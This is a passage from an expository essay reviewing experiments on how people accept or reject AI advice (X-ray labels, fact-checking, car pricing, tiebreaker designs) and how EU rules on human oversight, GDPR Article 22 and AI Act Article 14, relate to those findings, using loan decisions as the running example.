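People can be warier of an AI's advice without being better at judging it. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed lay participants X-rays labelled "fractured" or "not fractured" and asked them to quickly agree or disagree with each label. Participants saw the same 196 images twice, once with labels supposedly from an AI and once with labels supposedly from people, who were other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. The analysis of each experiment included 46 participants.

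Participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice from the AI than to advice from other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than to advice from radiologists. Van Maanen and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person gathers evidence for agreeing and for disagreeing until one reaches a threshold. The thresholds were generally higher for the AI's advice, so people wanted more evidence before deciding. They were also initially inclined to agree with advice from any source, and this effect was 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between the AI and people.

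In such models, a higher threshold usually makes decisions slower and more accurate. But in the first experiment, participants agreed with the AI and with people about equally often. In the second, they accepted correct advice about unbroken bones slightly more often from radiologists (92%) than from the AI (88%). The extra caution did not visibly help participants tell the AI's correct advice from its wrong advice.

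Participants were nevertheless good at the task. In the first experiment they agreed with 82% of right advice and 26% of wrong advice, so r was 0.82 and s was 0.74. The advice was right on about 65% of images, and the formula gives participants a much higher accuracy of roughly 79%. The researchers had chosen the fractures that were easiest to see and had made the advice wrong on a third of the images. If participants had treated advice from a 95% accurate model the same way, they would have been right on about 82% of images, 13 points below the model.

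### Automating only some of the cases

An AI's accuracy also varies from case to case, so a person may improve on it in some cases and do worse in others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied this with a fact-checking task in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026). About 1,500 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could also search the web.

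The estimates came from GPT-4o, a language model, which had no internet access. The researchers had calibrated them, so that about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true. Participants knew this.

With the AI's help, participants were right on 73.5% of statements, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following it. When the AI's estimate was 50%, following it would have been no better than tossing a coin, but participants were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants did worse than if they had followed it. In these cases, a is high and the condition for beating the AI is hard to meet.

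Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate indicated certainty than when it was 50%. This reduced effort did little harm. The overconfidence described earlier was a larger problem, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

The researchers then tested different ways of dividing the work, with 2,000 other people:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
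| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI where its estimate is clear, people without its estimates elsewhere | 74.7% |
| The AI where its estimate is clear, people with its estimates elsewhere | 74.9% |

Automating the clear cases was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than advising people on every case. With those cases automated, showing people the AI's estimates for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the benefit came from assigning each statement to either the AI or a person, depending on which was better at judging it. When people had to make every decision, the AI's advice raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points.

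A survey question about whether a model or an officer should decide loan applications would not cover this arrangement, because it treats all applications alike. The best division of work depends on which applications the officer judges better than the model does, and neither his preferences nor the applicants' show which those are.

The advantage over full automation was only 1.6 points, and it could shrink with a better AI, which would be uncertain about fewer statements. Every mistake also counted equally in the task. The method requires the AI's confidence estimates to stay calibrated. If a lender's model were confidently wrong about some group of applicants, such as people who had recently moved to the country, automating the cases that seemed clear would keep the officer from reviewing the applications where he could help most.

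### What lawmakers expect of the human

EU law treats human involvement as a protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions required by a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

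Whether a decision is solely automated can depend on how people use the output. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So if an officer copies every recommendation, the lender's process may still fall under Article 22.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

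This requirement does not apply yet, because the EU postponed it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas that include creditworthiness, recruitment and the administration of justice. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a lender could keep using an older model outside Article 14 for some time. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, has applied since 2018.

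Both articles make most sense if people who can intervene do so in the right cases. In Article 14, lawmakers acknowledged automation bias, the risk that overseers accept too many wrong recommendations (a low s in the formula), but they didn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting right ones. In the worked example, lowering r from 0.95 to 0.85 reduces accuracy by 8 points, while raising s from 0.30 to 0.60 increases it by only 6. A warning about automation bias could therefore make decisions worse if it led officers to reject more of both right and wrong recommendations.

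These rules serve other purposes besides accuracy. An applicant may want to explain a gap in her employment to someone who can take it into account, and to know who is responsible for the decision. Agudo and colleagues point out that court decisions must also be fair and correctable. A society could reasonably accept a few more mistakes for these benefits, but it should know that it may be doing so.

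The rules also complicate the arrangement that did best in the fact-checking experiment. If the model decided the clear loan applications by itself, those decisions would be solely automated, and the lender would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

### Making oversight work

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these experiments gave untrained people no more information than the system had, and used interfaces that did little to help them. Better training, information the system lacks and better interfaces might raise both r and s.

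The fact-checking experiment supports the argument about private information. Participants could look things up while the AI could not, and they improved on its estimate where it was unclear. A loan officer who has visited an applicant's workshop may know something decisive even when the model is confident. He still has to judge how much that knowledge is worth, and participants in the experiment tended to overrate what they knew.

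Results are less encouraging for a common design proposal, which is to show users more of what the system has calculated. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. Seeing the separate conclusions made people follow the advice more when the two agreed, but had no effect when they disagreed. The researchers had set the AI to be right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right.

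Written explanations improved accuracy in this experiment, but Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people following the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. For example, suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and explanations raise r from 0.80 to 0.88 but lower s from 0.40 to 0.32. By the formula, accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.74, even though people catch fewer of the AI's errors. A lender that measured only accuracy might wrongly conclude that its officers had become better at overseeing the AI.

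In-Mind suggests that systems should state their confidence in simple categories such as low, medium or high. Agarwal and colleagues tested a similar approach by reducing the AI's estimates to three levels. Accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 72.3% for exact estimates, which is practically the same. But the three levels still appeared as percentages, so the experiment did not test whether words work better than numbers.

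Asking for a person's judgment before showing the AI's worked better in an earlier experiment than it did for Agudo and colleagues. They describe a study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. People who answered before seeing wrong advice were more accurate and followed the advice less than those who saw it immediately. How well this works may depend on the task, or on how firmly people hold their first answer.

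Another approach uses a person's first judgment without asking them to reconsider it. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues tested this by combining existing judgments from ten datasets, including dermatologists' diagnoses and judgments of whether videos were fake. In all ten, the method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points overall.

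The reason lies in how people handled disagreement with the AI:

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Person who receives the AI's advice | Independent second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sides with the AI when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Sides against the AI when it is wrong | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly stuck to their own answers, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Since the AI was right on 77% of cases, the second person's greater willingness to side with it improved accuracy overall. But on the cases where the AI was wrong, this method was 12 points less accurate than advising people. If oversight is meant to catch the AI's mistakes, as Article 14 suggests, the method does that less well than advising people, despite its higher overall accuracy.

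It also takes more labor, because between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. Some of the improvement may come from having two people instead of one. The researchers assembled the results from separate judgments, so no tiebreaker knew that a colleague and an AI had already disagreed. A loan officer who knew about the disagreement might decide differently.

Training has the least direct support, although lawmakers rely on it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations must now take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, and that those using high-risk systems must ensure their overseers are competent. No experiment in this section randomly assigned people to training or no training. In the fact-checking experiment, everyone practised on five statements and saw the correct answer after each one they judged, yet their accuracy improved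 little with experience.

Skill at the task appears to matter more. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues found that those who did better alone also did better with an AI. This suggests teaching officers to assess loan files accurately before teaching them about automation bias, though a link between existing skill and accuracy does not prove that a course would produce the same benefit.
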